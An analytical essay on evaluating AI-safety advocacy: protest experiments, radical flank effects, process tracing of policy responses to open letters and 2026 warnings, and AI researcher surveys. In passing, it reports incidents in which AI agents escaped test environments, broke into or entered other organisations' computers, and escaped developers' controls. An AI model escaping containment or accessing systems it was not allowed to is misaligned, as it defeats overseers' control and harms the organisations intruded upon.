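In *Feinberg et al., 2020*, a set of online notes on the paper, Ozden argues that such experiments show every participant a protest, while in real life far more people hear about disruptive protests than peaceful ones. Suppose a peaceful rally reaches 100,000 people and raises support among them by 2 percentage points, winning 2,000 new supporters. A blockade that reaches 5 million people would have to raise support by only 0.04 percentage points to win as many. The argument works only if the blockade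 raises support among the people who hear about it, because if it lowers support, a larger audience means more damage.

To tell which is the case, researchers need a control group that hears about no protest. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint, had one. Compared with that group, people who heard about extreme tactics were less supportive of the activist group, of climate policies such as a carbon tax, and of joining the climate movement. More extreme tactics reduced support further. For those tactics, at least, more publicity would not have solved the problem.

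A tactic that makes the average person less willing to join could still bring in members. If one in 1,000 of the 5 million people who hear about a blockade joins because of it, the group gains 5,000 members, however annoyed everyone else is. An experiment with a few hundred participants would probably not include any of them. Sign-up records would include them but wouldn't measure the annoyance, so an evaluator needs both records and experiments.

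### Violent and nonviolent protest in the 1960s

The political scientist Omar Wasow measured how protests affected votes by comparing American counties within 100 miles of a Black-led protest in the two years before a presidential election with similar counties farther away. Among counties that were at least 90% white, nearby nonviolent protests raised the Democratic share of the vote by about 1.6 percentage points. Protests in which protesters used violence lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points. Wasow attributed the difference largely to the press, which tended to write about rights after nonviolent protests and about riots after violent ones.

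After the assassination of Martin Luther King on 4 April 1968, 137 violent protests broke out, nearly all within a week. Wasow also used rainfall in that week as an instrument to predict where they happened, and estimated that they lowered the Democratic vote share in nearby counties by 5.6 to 7.9 percentage points that November. Rain in the days before the assassination, or later in April when there were few protests, had no significant relationship with the vote, as one would expect if rain affected the vote only by preventing unrest.

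Without the rainfall method, Wasow's estimate for the same protests was only 1.6 to 1.8 points. The rainfall estimate applies to places where the weather determined whether unrest happened, and voters there may have reacted more strongly. Rain may also have affected the vote in a way he did not detect. He used an effect of about 2 points when he simulated the 1968 election without the violence. Hubert Humphrey, the Democrat who lost that election to Richard Nixon, won about three-quarters of the simulations.

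The political scientist Ryan Enos told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that people should be cautious about applying these results to the present, because the destruction of the 1960s was far greater and racial politics were different. Another reason for caution with AI is that Wasow's result is about violence committed by protesters, while Yudkowsky's op-ed proposed that governments use force to uphold a treaty and did not call on protesters to use it.

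### Whether extremists help moderates

A movement's extreme members may change how people see its moderate ones. The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term *radical flank effect* for this in 1984. The effect is positive if moderates look more reasonable by comparison, and negative if the public decides that the whole movement is unreasonable.

Haines examined donations to seven American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970 and concluded that radical action led white donors to give more to the moderate ones (Waging Nonviolence, 2022). These labels are relative, since he counted King's organisation, the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, among the radicals and the NAACP among the moderates. His figures cannot rule out that the extra money came because civil rights had become the leading issue of the day.

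Experiments avoid that problem. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments, with 2,772 people, on animal rights and climate change. People supported a moderate group more when they also read about a radical one. The effect came from radical tactics, such as destroying property, not from a radical agenda. Two of the three researchers had also worked on *The Activist's Dilemma*, and the findings are compatible, since a blockade can lower support for the people who carry it out and raise support for a more moderate group.

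In later experiments, radical tactics appear to hurt the radicals themselves fairly consistently, but they help moderates in only some studies. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues had people read fictional newspaper articles about protests. A radical flank raised support for the moderates in a British experiment with 485 people, but in an American one with 455, it lowered support for the radicals instead. The preprint on climate tactics found no benefit to a moderate group. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two further studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which extreme tactics hurt the activists who used them but did not measurably reduce support for the wider climate movement.

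### The motorway protests of 2022

The best-known evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements. In November 2022, the British climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. The researchers knew the dates in advance, so they had the pollster YouGov interview 1,741 people on the Friday before, and 1,415 of the same people in the week or so after the protests ended. The questions covered Just Stop Oil, climate policy and Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental group.

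Support for the goals of Friends of the Earth rose from 50.4% to 53.7%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown the most also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) cites the rise as evidence of the radical flank effect and estimates that it represents about two million additional supporters. The fund gives money to disruptive climate groups, so it has an interest in that interpretation.

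The figures support a smaller claim. On the survey's scales, average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points, from 2.71 to 2.92, and each extra point of awareness went with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth. Even if greater awareness was a cause, it would explain only about 0.02 points (0.21 × 0.09) of the 0.06-point rise in average support, or about a third. The protests might also have changed the minds of people who already knew Just Stop Oil well, which this calculation would miss. But the United Nations climate conference COP27, which ran from 6 to 18 November, was another obvious influence.

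Social Change Lab acknowledged that the conference might explain the overall rise. It argued for a separate effect because awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with support for Friends of the Earth but not with support for climate policies. If news about the conference explained both the awareness and the support for Friends of the Earth, one would expect a link with support for climate policies too. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive. Someone who had become interested in environmental groups might have noticed Just Stop Oil and warmed to Friends of the Earth without either causing the other. The first interview also presented the two groups side by side, which may have made Friends of the Earth look more moderate than it would have on the news.

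There were also signs of polarisation. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become less supportive of climate policies if they identified little with Friends of the Earth, and more supportive if they identified with it. The difference between the two groups was small enough to be due to chance.

### What this implies for protests about AI

No published experiment or panel survey seems to have measured whether a protest about AI changed public support for a pause, brought in members who would not otherwise have joined, or made milder groups more or less popular. Any forecast therefore has to rely on evidence from other movements.

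The activist's dilemma applies most clearly to blockades. Members of Stop AI blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco in early 2025, and the experiments suggest that people who heard about it would have thought less of the group. The dilemma applies less clearly to the hunger strikes that a few activists held outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind that September. A hunger strike can attract reporters, but it harms only the striker and blocks no traffic, so it doesn't fit the researchers' definition of an extreme action. An ordinary march fits the definition even less. It probably loses a movement little support, but reporters may ignore it.

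A positive radical flank effect requires an audience that has heard of both groups and can tell them apart. Just Stop Oil met this condition easily, since 87% of British adults in the first survey said they had heard of it. Social Change Lab suggested that the effect may work best in large movements with a clear division between radicals and moderates. In spring 2023, many Americans learned of the pause letter and the TIME op-ed from the same day's news and had little reason to see two factions. Yudkowsky also made his radical demand through a conventional tactic, a magazine article, and in the experiments by Simpson and colleagues a radical agenda did not help the moderates. This research gives little support to defenders of the op-ed who say that it made the pause letter look reasonable.

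By September 2026, Amodei and many employees of AI companies had called for slower progress, which made it clearer that protesters who wanted a complete halt were the radical flank. If their protests had a positive flank effect, it would have raised support for people like Amodei, who runs one of the companies they wanted to stop. Campaigners looking at the same poll would count that support as a gain if they thought slower progress was a step towards a halt, or as a loss if they thought it gave the companies an excuse to continue.

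A campaign planning a large protest could repeat the motorway study at modest cost, asking people before and after the protest about the protesters, a milder group and a pause in AI development. Interviewing a separate set of people only afterwards would show whether the first interview had affected the answers. For a protest of a few dozen people that hardly anyone hears about, an experiment makes more sense. Participants could read about a march, a blockade or no protest, then say what they think of each group and whether they would like to hear from one. The number who leave an email address would be a small but real measure of recruitment.

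## Tracing an episode's influence on policy

Campaigners want members, press coverage and public support largely because these may lead governments to act. A pollster can interview thousands of people, but each government decision happens only once. There was only one AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, for example, and nobody can estimate the average effect of an open letter from one summit.

A single decision can leave hundreds of records, including drafts, emails, diaries, minutes and speeches. Evaluators can learn from them through *process tracing*, which BetterEvaluation's guide *Process Tracing* describes as using clues within one case to decide between possible explanations. An evaluator first writes down at least two explanations of the same decision. For example, the pause letter may have led a parliament to regulate general-purpose AI models, or ChatGPT may have done so and the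 letter changed nothing. She then works out what the records would contain if each explanation were true, and looks for it. In *Understanding Process Tracing*, the political scientist David Collier (2011) complained that scholars often invoke the method without understanding it properly or applying it rigorously.

### Four tests

The weakest test is the *straw in the wind*. Passing it makes an explanation a little more likely, and failing it a little less. Suppose a minister mentions the dangers of AI more often in the month after an open letter. She may have read the letter, or only the same news as everyone else.

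An explanation must pass a *hoop test* to survive, but passing is only weak evidence that it is true. Dates often provide such a test. California's governor signed several AI bills on 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In even-numbered years, the state's constitution bars both houses from passing most bills after 31 August. Unless these were urgency measures, which legislators may pass later, the legislature had passed the bills before any of the September warnings, so those warnings cannot have caused their passage. At most, Coxon could have influenced the governor's decision to sign them a day later. The July break-ins by AI agents happened early enough to pass the same test, but that alone does not show that they influenced the bills.

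A *smoking gun* is evidence that strongly supports an explanation, such as an email from a minister's adviser, sent before the decision, proposing a summit because of the letter. Such emails are rare. BetterEvaluation notes that failing to find a smoking gun weakens an explanation without eliminating it, and that finding one does not definitively rule out the alternatives. Even with the adviser's email, the minister may have had other reasons to agree.

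*Doubly decisive* evidence confirms one explanation and rules out the others. An example would be minutes showing that a committee's members voted against holding a hearing on AI, then reversed their vote a week later, each giving the letter as the only reason. BetterEvaluation warns that evaluators rarely have evidence this strong.

### How much one clue should change an estimate

The tests differ in degree, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, expresses those degrees as numbers. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a letter mattered to a decision. She then finds that the official in charge cited it. She judges that there was an 80% chance he would cite the letter if it had mattered, and a 20% chance if it had not.

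It helps to imagine 100 such decisions. The letter mattered in 30 of them, and officials cited it in 24 of those. It made no difference in the other 70, but officials cited it in 14 of those anyway. There are therefore 38 decisions with a citation, and the letter mattered in 24 of them:

0.30 × 0.80 / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 63%

If the official had not cited the letter, the estimate would have fallen to about 10%.

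The table applies the same calculation to the four tests, again starting from 30%. The probabilities of finding each clue are invented.

| Test | Chance of finding the clue if the letter mattered | Chance if it did not | Estimate if found | Estimate if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 39% | 22% |
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 45% | 4% |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 1% | 90% | 26% |
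| Doubly decisive | 95% | 1% | 98% | 2% |

The starting probability is a judgement, and people who start with different figures will still disagree after seeing the same evidence. The citation above would move a sceptic from 5% to 17% and an enthusiast from 60% to 86%.

An analyst can also easily count one clue twice. If two officials cite the letter independently, the estimate rises from 30% to 87%. But if both were reading from the same briefing note, the second citation adds almost nothing, and the estimate should stay near 63%, its level after the first citation.

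### Citations that come after the decision

The 20% chance that an official would cite the letter without having been influenced by it is probably too low in many cases. A politician who has already decided to regulate AI will look for respected people who agree with her, and a letter signed by a thousand experts provides them. If the chance is 60% instead, finding a citation raises the probability that the letter influenced the official only from 30% to 36%.

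Rishi Sunak, for example, quoted the extinction statement in full in a speech on AI on 26 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit. He or his speechwriter clearly found it useful. But his government had announced the summit on 7 June, so the speech can't show why he decided to hold it.

The dates around the announcement are more informative. On 24 May, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the government's account lists existential threats among the risks they discussed. All three company heads signed the extinction statement, which appeared on 30 May. The government announced the summit eight days later.

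The statement came before the announcement, but some of its most prominent signatories had already told Sunak about the danger in private. Eight days is also a short time to plan an international summit and win American support for it. If officials had decided on the summit by 29 May, the statement did not cause that decision, although it may have made the summit easier to defend and persuaded other governments to attend. Outsiders cannot settle the question from the public dates, because those dates show when Sunak announced the summit, not when he decided to hold it.

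 Cabinet papers could settle the matter, but departments normally transfer them to the National Archives only after twenty years.

Officials can also hide an influence. Few ministers would want to say that an article contemplating airstrikes had shaped their policy. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a minister would cite the TIME op-ed if it had mattered, and a 2% chance if it had not. If she doesn't cite it, the estimated probability that it mattered falls from 30% to 28%, so the absence of citations is very weak evidence that the op-ed achieved nothing.

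### Washington and Brussels in spring 2023

The pause letter and the TIME op-ed both came up at a White House press briefing the day after they made the news. The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), the official transcript for 30 March, shows that they were received very differently. A reporter first asked whether the administration would regulate AI, as the letter's signatories wanted. Jean-Pierre answered seriously, saying that the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published the previous October, already covered the challenges the letter raised and that a "comprehensive process" was under way.

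The reporter then quoted an expert who had written that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked Jean-Pierre whether she agreed that this did not sound good. She and others laughed, and she told him his delivery was "quite something". She repeated that there was a process, and thanked him for the drama. The next reporter apologised for turning to a more serious topic. The transcript doesn't name the expert, but Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* identifies the quotation as Yudkowsky's and the reporter as its own Peter Doocy.

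This is good evidence that the op-ed got the White House's attention, but not that it changed anything there. Jean-Pierre would probably have pointed to an existing process whether or not the op-ed had worried anyone. President Biden signed an executive order on AI that October, but if the process was already under way in March, neither text started that process.

The laughter is weak evidence of a loss of credibility. Doocy had framed the question as a joke, so people may have been laughing at him as much as at Yudkowsky. The joke did reach the press, however, and the Independent led its headline with the laugh in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means* (Asher, 2023). There is less sign that the ridicule spread to the pause letter, because moments after laughing, Jean-Pierre said that the White House had seen the letter and understood its signatories' concerns.

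The pause letter had a clearer effect in Brussels. Twelve members of the European Parliament published their own open letter, *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023), which MLex's *EU lawmakers call for international rules on 'very powerful' AI systems* (2023) dates to 17 April. The signatories included Dragoş Tudorache and Brando Benifei, who were leading the Parliament's work on the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. They wrote that they shared some of the pause letter's concerns but disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements". They agreed with what they called its core message, that powerful AI needed significant political attention. They promised rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT, and asked Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and President Biden to convene a global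 summit.

The pause letter almost certainly helped cause these members' reply, since they had little apparent reason to publish this text, in this form, without it. That doesn't show that the letter also helped cause the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The members gave a rival explanation, writing that the arrival of powerful AI and the public's access to it had "prompted us to pause and reflect". They may have understated the letter's influence, since they thought it alarmist. Fox News reported that Tudorache called the proposed pause "unnecessarily alarmist".

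The pause letter can't have introduced the idea of regulating general-purpose AI to the EU, because national governments had already included provisions on it in their negotiating position of December 2022, almost four months earlier. The letter could still have made the Parliament's version stricter. Parliament adopted its rules for foundation models in June 2023, but France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules that autumn, before negotiators agreed on the final law in December. Any influence the letter had in April therefore also had to last through months of negotiation. An evaluator could compare drafts of the Parliament's text from before and after the letter's release on 29 March. If the same duties appear in an early March draft, the letter did not add them.

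The reply also shows how a warning can influence policymakers who reject its main demand. None of the twelve members endorsed a six-month pause. A campaigner would have recorded the reply as a failure if they counted only support for the pause, but as a success if they counted any mention by a politician.

### Von der Leyen's speech

Von der Leyen used the language of the September 2026 warnings within days. In her State of the Union speech on 16 September, she said chief executives of the most advanced companies had told the EU it was time "to pace the frontier". Eunews' *AI and climate* (2026) reports that she also promised to invite leading AI laboratories to Brussels to discuss how to support the industry's efforts to do so.

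Amodei had published *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days earlier, so her wording is close to a smoking gun for the claim that calls from the industry influenced the speech. It is weaker evidence that Amodei's essay in particular did, because employees of AI companies had titled their July letter "Pacing the Frontier". If drafts of the speech show that the phrase first appeared after 12 September, the essay is the more likely source.

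In her invitation, she also assumed that companies want help to slow down, which would have been odd if none of them had said so. The warnings therefore probably contributed to the invitation. They weren't the only influence, because her argument also rested on the break-ins. According to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026), she described AI agents escaping their test environments as an early sign of worse to come, and said that developers had been raising alarms since the Hugging Face incident. Those developers might include Coxon, but they might equally be the people who signed the July letter.

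The policy in von der Leyen's speech was modest. Help Net Security noted that she gave no date for the meeting with the laboratories. She also committed the EU to work with Canada, Britain and other partners on testing advanced models. Much of the speech's AI section was about using the technology in industry and health care, and *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) emphasised her view that Europe could benefit from AI without building the leading models. That view gives her a reason of her own to favour slower progress, since a slowdown would mainly affect American companies.

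### Bills in Congress

Senator Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence shows why an evaluator should divide a policy into stages. Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September, so the September warnings came too late to prompt it. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders's office justified the bill by citing incidents in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta systems had escaped controls or entered other organisations' computers.

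Some earlier warnings came before the bill and so could have influenced it. In NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026), Sanders cites Amodei's remark that AI systems were "unpredictable and difficult to control" and a July warning from more than 1,000 scientists at AI companies, apparently the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. But he may have cited them only to support a position he already held, since NDTV describes him as "again" calling for a pause.

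The bill's full text was not yet public on 3 September, and Sanders and Casar unveiled it on 23 September, so the warnings could have influenced the bill between those dates. At the launch, Casar said that the bill would ban "AI building AI", according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). If an early draft lacked that ban, an evaluator would have reason to ask whether the September warnings about self-improving AI led the sponsors to add it.

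The warnings may also have led people to support the bill. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports endorsements from current employees of AI companies, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI and Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind. Supporting a bill that could send their managers to prison takes some courage, and Coxon's example may have made it easier. Asking them whether they had agreed to endorse the bill before he resigned would help test this.

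Another bill gives a rough idea of how the break-ins could influence policy without the September warnings. Scripps News reports that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act within days of OpenAI's disclosure in July. It would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models. Members of Congress were evidently ready to respond to an alarming incident on their own, so the initial estimate of the chance that Coxon caused any later bill should be lower.

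### Trump and the White House Accord

President Trump rejected calls for new guardrails on AI in September, and on 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that he wanted no part of international AI regulation. His refusal is weak evidence on whether the warnings backfired, because he had revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and would have been expected to refuse anyway. To show a backlash, an evaluator would need evidence that his position had hardened, such as a plan for stricter rules that the White House dropped after the warnings.

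A week later, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026) reports that the accord asks companies to adopt strong safety checks and let outside groups audit them, and that it acknowledges government regulation might be needed in future. The accord was signed 17 days after Amodei's essay, and he had also proposed outside evaluators. Those facts alone are not enough to credit him with the accord.

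Reporters soon described a different origin. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to a conversation between Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, at a state dinner the week before. According to *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Zuckerberg afterwards talked to Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, about principles for the executives' next meeting with Trump, and then circulated a draft. Politico confirmed the account with five people familiar with the meeting, two of whom said that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text.

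All these sources are anonymous, and anyone close to Zuckerberg has a reason to exaggerate his role. House Speaker Mike Johnson's public remarks don't help much. In *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump* (2026), he predicts that the gathering will be remembered as one of the most historic ever, but he might have said that wherever the idea came from. Still, several sources in two newsrooms gave the same account, so it is probably broadly right.

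If so, it explains who proposed the Accord but doesn't rule out the warnings as a cause. The *2019 Addendum To accompany David Collier's 2011 Process Tracing Article* (2019) notes that rival explanations are not always mutually exclusive. NDTV reports that Zuckerberg and Johnson discussed concerns about AI regulation over dinner. The warnings, the break-ins, the Sanders bill or the approaching elections could have made regulation worth discussing that week. Zuckerberg might even have proposed a voluntary accord because the warnings had made a binding law more likely.

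Messages between Zuckerberg and Huang would be the best evidence. If Zuckerberg wrote that the industry needed to offer something because of Amodei's essay, that would be smoking-gun evidence of the essay's influence. If he had been circulating similar principles in August, the claim that the September warnings were the source of the idea would fail a hoop test, though the warnings might still have persuaded others to sign.

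Even proof that the warnings led to the Accord would not show that they helped. Stan reports that the Accord has no penalties and no timeline. Zuckerberg called it a start, but a voluntary promise can also give legislators an excuse not to pass a law. Before the Accord, Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that her FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits, "doesn't work on the voluntary system". If her colleagues later cite the Accord as a reason to vote against that bill, campaigners who wanted binding rules should count the Accord as a loss.

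### Looking for a backlash

Evaluators need to test claims of harm in the same way. Amodei suggested that sensational warnings in 2023 and 2024 contributed to a political backlash, and some later events are consistent with that. In February 2025, for example, Vice-President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. But he would also have had reason to say this if he cared mainly about American companies or competition with China. Soares and Jahangir report that US officials made the argument about competition with China again in September 2026.

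The timing also counts against a quick backlash to the TIME op-ed. Within nine months of its publication, Biden had signed his executive order, Sunak had held his summit, and the EU had agreed on the AI Act. The op-ed could have done slower damage that appeared only after the American government changed, but the change of government is itself a strong rival explanation for any such damage.

The September warnings also did not start the campaign against stricter AI rules, because technology investors were already funding candidates who favoured looser rules by June 2026. The warnings might have made that campaign larger. Campaign finance filings give the date and size of donations, and quarterly lobbying reports show what companies spent. An evaluator could check whether donations rose faster after 8 September than before, and whether fundraising emails quoted Coxon or Amodei. An email that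 showed Coxon's photograph and asked for money to stop "the doomers" would be much better evidence of the warnings' effect than a rise in donations.

A bill's list of co-sponsors can show whether an issue is becoming partisan among politicians, which may happen at a different time than among voters. Suppose a bill has 30 Democratic and 20 Republican co-sponsors before a warning, and 60 Democrats and 12 Republicans a month later. The total has risen from 50 to 72, but the bill has lost eight Republicans. That loss could matter more than the gain, because most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate and neither party usually has that many seats. Congress publishes the date on which each member joins or withdraws, so an evaluator can check whether Republicans left just after the warning and then ask them why.

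She should also compare bills that differ in how much they would require. The AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act each had a Democratic and a Republican sponsor, while the Sanders bill came from a Democrat and an independent who sits with the Democrats. This suggests that the cause as a whole had not become partisan by September, even if the most radical proposal had supporters on only one side.

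Damage is hardest to find when a warning leads someone to drop a proposal before making it public. Suppose a Republican senator had planned a modest bill on AI testing, read that activists wanted data centres bombed, and quietly dropped it. No vote, speech or list of sponsors would show this. The evidence would be in a draft on a staff member's computer and perhaps an email explaining why work stopped. The US Freedom of Information Act does not cover Congress, and the public generally cannot request a president's records until five years after the president leaves office. For several years, an evaluator would therefore have to rely on interviews with staff.

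She should first ask them what they were working on before the episode and request the draft, then ask what made them stop. If she begins by asking whether the op-ed did harm, people who disliked it will probably say yes. She should also ask the same questions of staff whose bills went ahead, because the blunt warning may have made a modest bill easier for some of them to propose.

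## Researchers' attitudes and the loss of credibility

Many critics of blunt warnings worry more about how AI researchers will react than about how senators will. Politicians and journalists ask researchers whether a danger is real, and campaigns need researchers as witnesses and signatories. If the TIME op-ed made many researchers stop listening, that could outweigh a good deal of public support.

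### Competence and honesty

People may distrust a speaker because they think he doesn't understand the subject, or because they think he understands it but isn't saying what he believes. In the early 1950s, the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale called these two parts of credibility "expertise" and "trustworthiness". Critics mostly doubt Yudkowsky's expertise and Amodei's trustworthiness.

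A pollster can measure perceived competence and honesty separately by asking people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well a speaker understands AI and how honestly he states his views. A single question about trust would mix the two. Suppose Yudkowsky scores 3 for competence and 7 for honesty, and Amodei scores 7 and 3. Both average 5, but they would need different remedies. Yudkowsky would gain nothing by being franker and would do better to make claims that other researchers can check. More technical detail from Amodei would not change anyone's mind about his motives.

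An experimenter could check that the questions measure different things by telling a random half of her participants that Coxon left Anthropic before his shares vested. That should raise his score for honesty without changing his score for competence.

Insiders often seem competent but raise doubts about their honesty. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes video interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. When the conversation turned to marketing, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her.

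People who distrust a speaker may still come to accept the message. In 1951 Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles attributed to different sources. They attributed one article, about nuclear submarines, to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper Pravda. At first the trusted sources persuaded more students, but four weeks later the difference had mostly disappeared, apparently because students no longer connected the argument with its source. Later experiments found this effect only under certain conditions. Still, a researcher who scoffed at Yudkowsky in April 2023 could have accepted part of his argument by June, so an evaluator should ask about the speaker and the claim separately.

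### Why losses are hard to see

Nobody records the meetings that researchers decide not to offer or the papers they decide not to read, but a campaign can partly make up for this by logging its invitations and the replies. Suppose 60 of 200 researchers accept invitations in the year before an article and 45 of 200 accept in the year after. Acceptances have fallen by a quarter, which is more than the 20% break-even point in the earlier example about volunteers. But the difference of 7.5 percentage points is only 1.7 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. The log also covers only the researchers the campaign chose to invite.

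Public criticism is easier to find, but many of the critics may have disagreed all along. In summer 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how far people's concerns about future AI risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 59% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". With that many sceptics in the field, a blunt article could draw hundreds of scornful posts from researchers even if the author lost no sympathisers. An evaluator should therefore look up what each critic had written before the article, and count as losses only those who had been sympathetic or undecided. She will still miss people who became less sympathetic without saying so.

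A public warning can also do harm by keeping researchers' concern low, which would look like no change in surveys taken before and after it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many AI experts knew little about the core ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least were the least concerned. If reading about AI safety makes people more concerned, an op-ed that puts researchers off reading about it would have this effect. But the causation may also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read.

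### Researchers before and after the warnings of 2023

There is little experimental evidence about researchers so far, because only ten self-described experts completed both of Kestin and Soares's surveys at Harvard. The best evidence comes from AI Impacts, which has repeatedly surveyed people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals, using mostly identical questions. One round ran from June to August 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The next ran in October 2023, after the pause letter, the TIME op-ed and the extinction statement. AI Impacts ran another in December 2024 and published it in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

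The table compares only questions that kept the same wording. The figures for the latest round come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), and the rest come from Grace and colleagues and from their preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). A dash means Portfolio gives no figure.

| | Summer 2022 | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 17% | 15% | 10% |
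| Researchers in the analysis | 738 | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, median | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Same question, average | 15.7% | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Gave at least a 10% chance of "extremely bad" long-run outcomes | 48% | 38% | – |
| Thought people's concerns were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstanding | 59% | 55% | – |
| Wanted society to give AI safety research more priority | 68% | 70% | 72% |

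Researchers' answers to the extinction question hardly changed between 2022 and 2023. Only 149 people answered it in 2022, because AI Impacts gives each question to a random part of the sample. With so few answers, the true change in the average was probably somewhere between a fall of 3 points and a rise of 4. The surveys would have shown a collapse of belief after the warnings, but they might have missed a modest loss.

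People who think the warnings backfired can point instead to the share of researchers who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, which fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. That fall is far too large to be sampling error. However, researchers also gave a lower average probability to extremely good outcomes, so they seem to have moved away from both extremes. The 2022 figure is also less reliable, because only 559 of that year's 738 participants answered this question, compared with 2,704 of 2,778 in 2023. If everyone who left early in 2022 would have given less than 10%, the true figure for that year was about 36%, and there was no fall. The early leavers probably explain some of the fall, but not all of it.

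The question about misunderstanding comes closest to measuring credibility. If the pause letter and the op-ed had convinced researchers that people who fear AI don't know what they are talking about, the 59% should have risen. It fell to 55%, a change small enough to be chance if only about 150 people answered in 2022. This is decent evidence against a large loss of credibility. But the question was about "people's concerns", so the op-ed could have ruined a researcher's opinion of Yudkowsky without changing the researcher's answer.

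The warnings might also have cancelled out a rise in concern that would otherwise have happened. Between the same two surveys, researchers' estimate of when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Their answers to the extinction question showed no matching rise in concern, though one might expect people who think such machines are nearer to worry more about them. The surveys can't show whether distrust of the warnings was the reason.

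By December 2024 the median had doubled to 10%, but this reflected a small shift in answers. Many people answer such questions with round numbers like 5% or 10%. Across the three versions of the extinction question, the share who gave at least 10% rose from about 47% in 2023 to 51%, just enough to move the median to 10%. The median also doesn't show how widely researchers disagree. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that a quarter of them put the chance at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more. A warning could push these groups further apart without changing the median.

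The falling response rate is a more serious problem, because a researcher who has come to think the subject foolish may ignore a survey about it. Suppose that 5 of every 100 researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 ignored the survey for that reason but would have answered a year earlier, and that all 5 would have given less than 10%. With their answers, the share who gave at least 10% would have been 34% instead of 51%, and researchers would have appeared less concerned than before.

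That is a worst case, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives reasons to think such bias is small. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid people to take part. Respondents who had given little thought to the social effects of very advanced AI had the same median as everyone else, 5%. But a tiny informal poll suggested that about 10% of nonrespondents might have refused because of their opinions, though AI Impacts doubted the figure was that high. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the 2024 sample, since those companies now publish less.

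Researchers' views on how fast AI should progress hardly changed with their views on its danger. The share who said they would feel most optimistic about humanity's future if AI progress were slower was 35% in 2023 and 34% in 2024. Among all respondents, the share who wanted much slower progress grew from 5% to 9%. So a researcher may accept that the danger is real and still reject a pause, and a campaigner shouldn't take that rejection as a sign of distrust.

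Other surveys use different questions or samples, so they can't extend the series. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts judged in late 2025 that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. A catastrophe there could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far less severe than extinction. Portfolio also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, though a person can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about something else.

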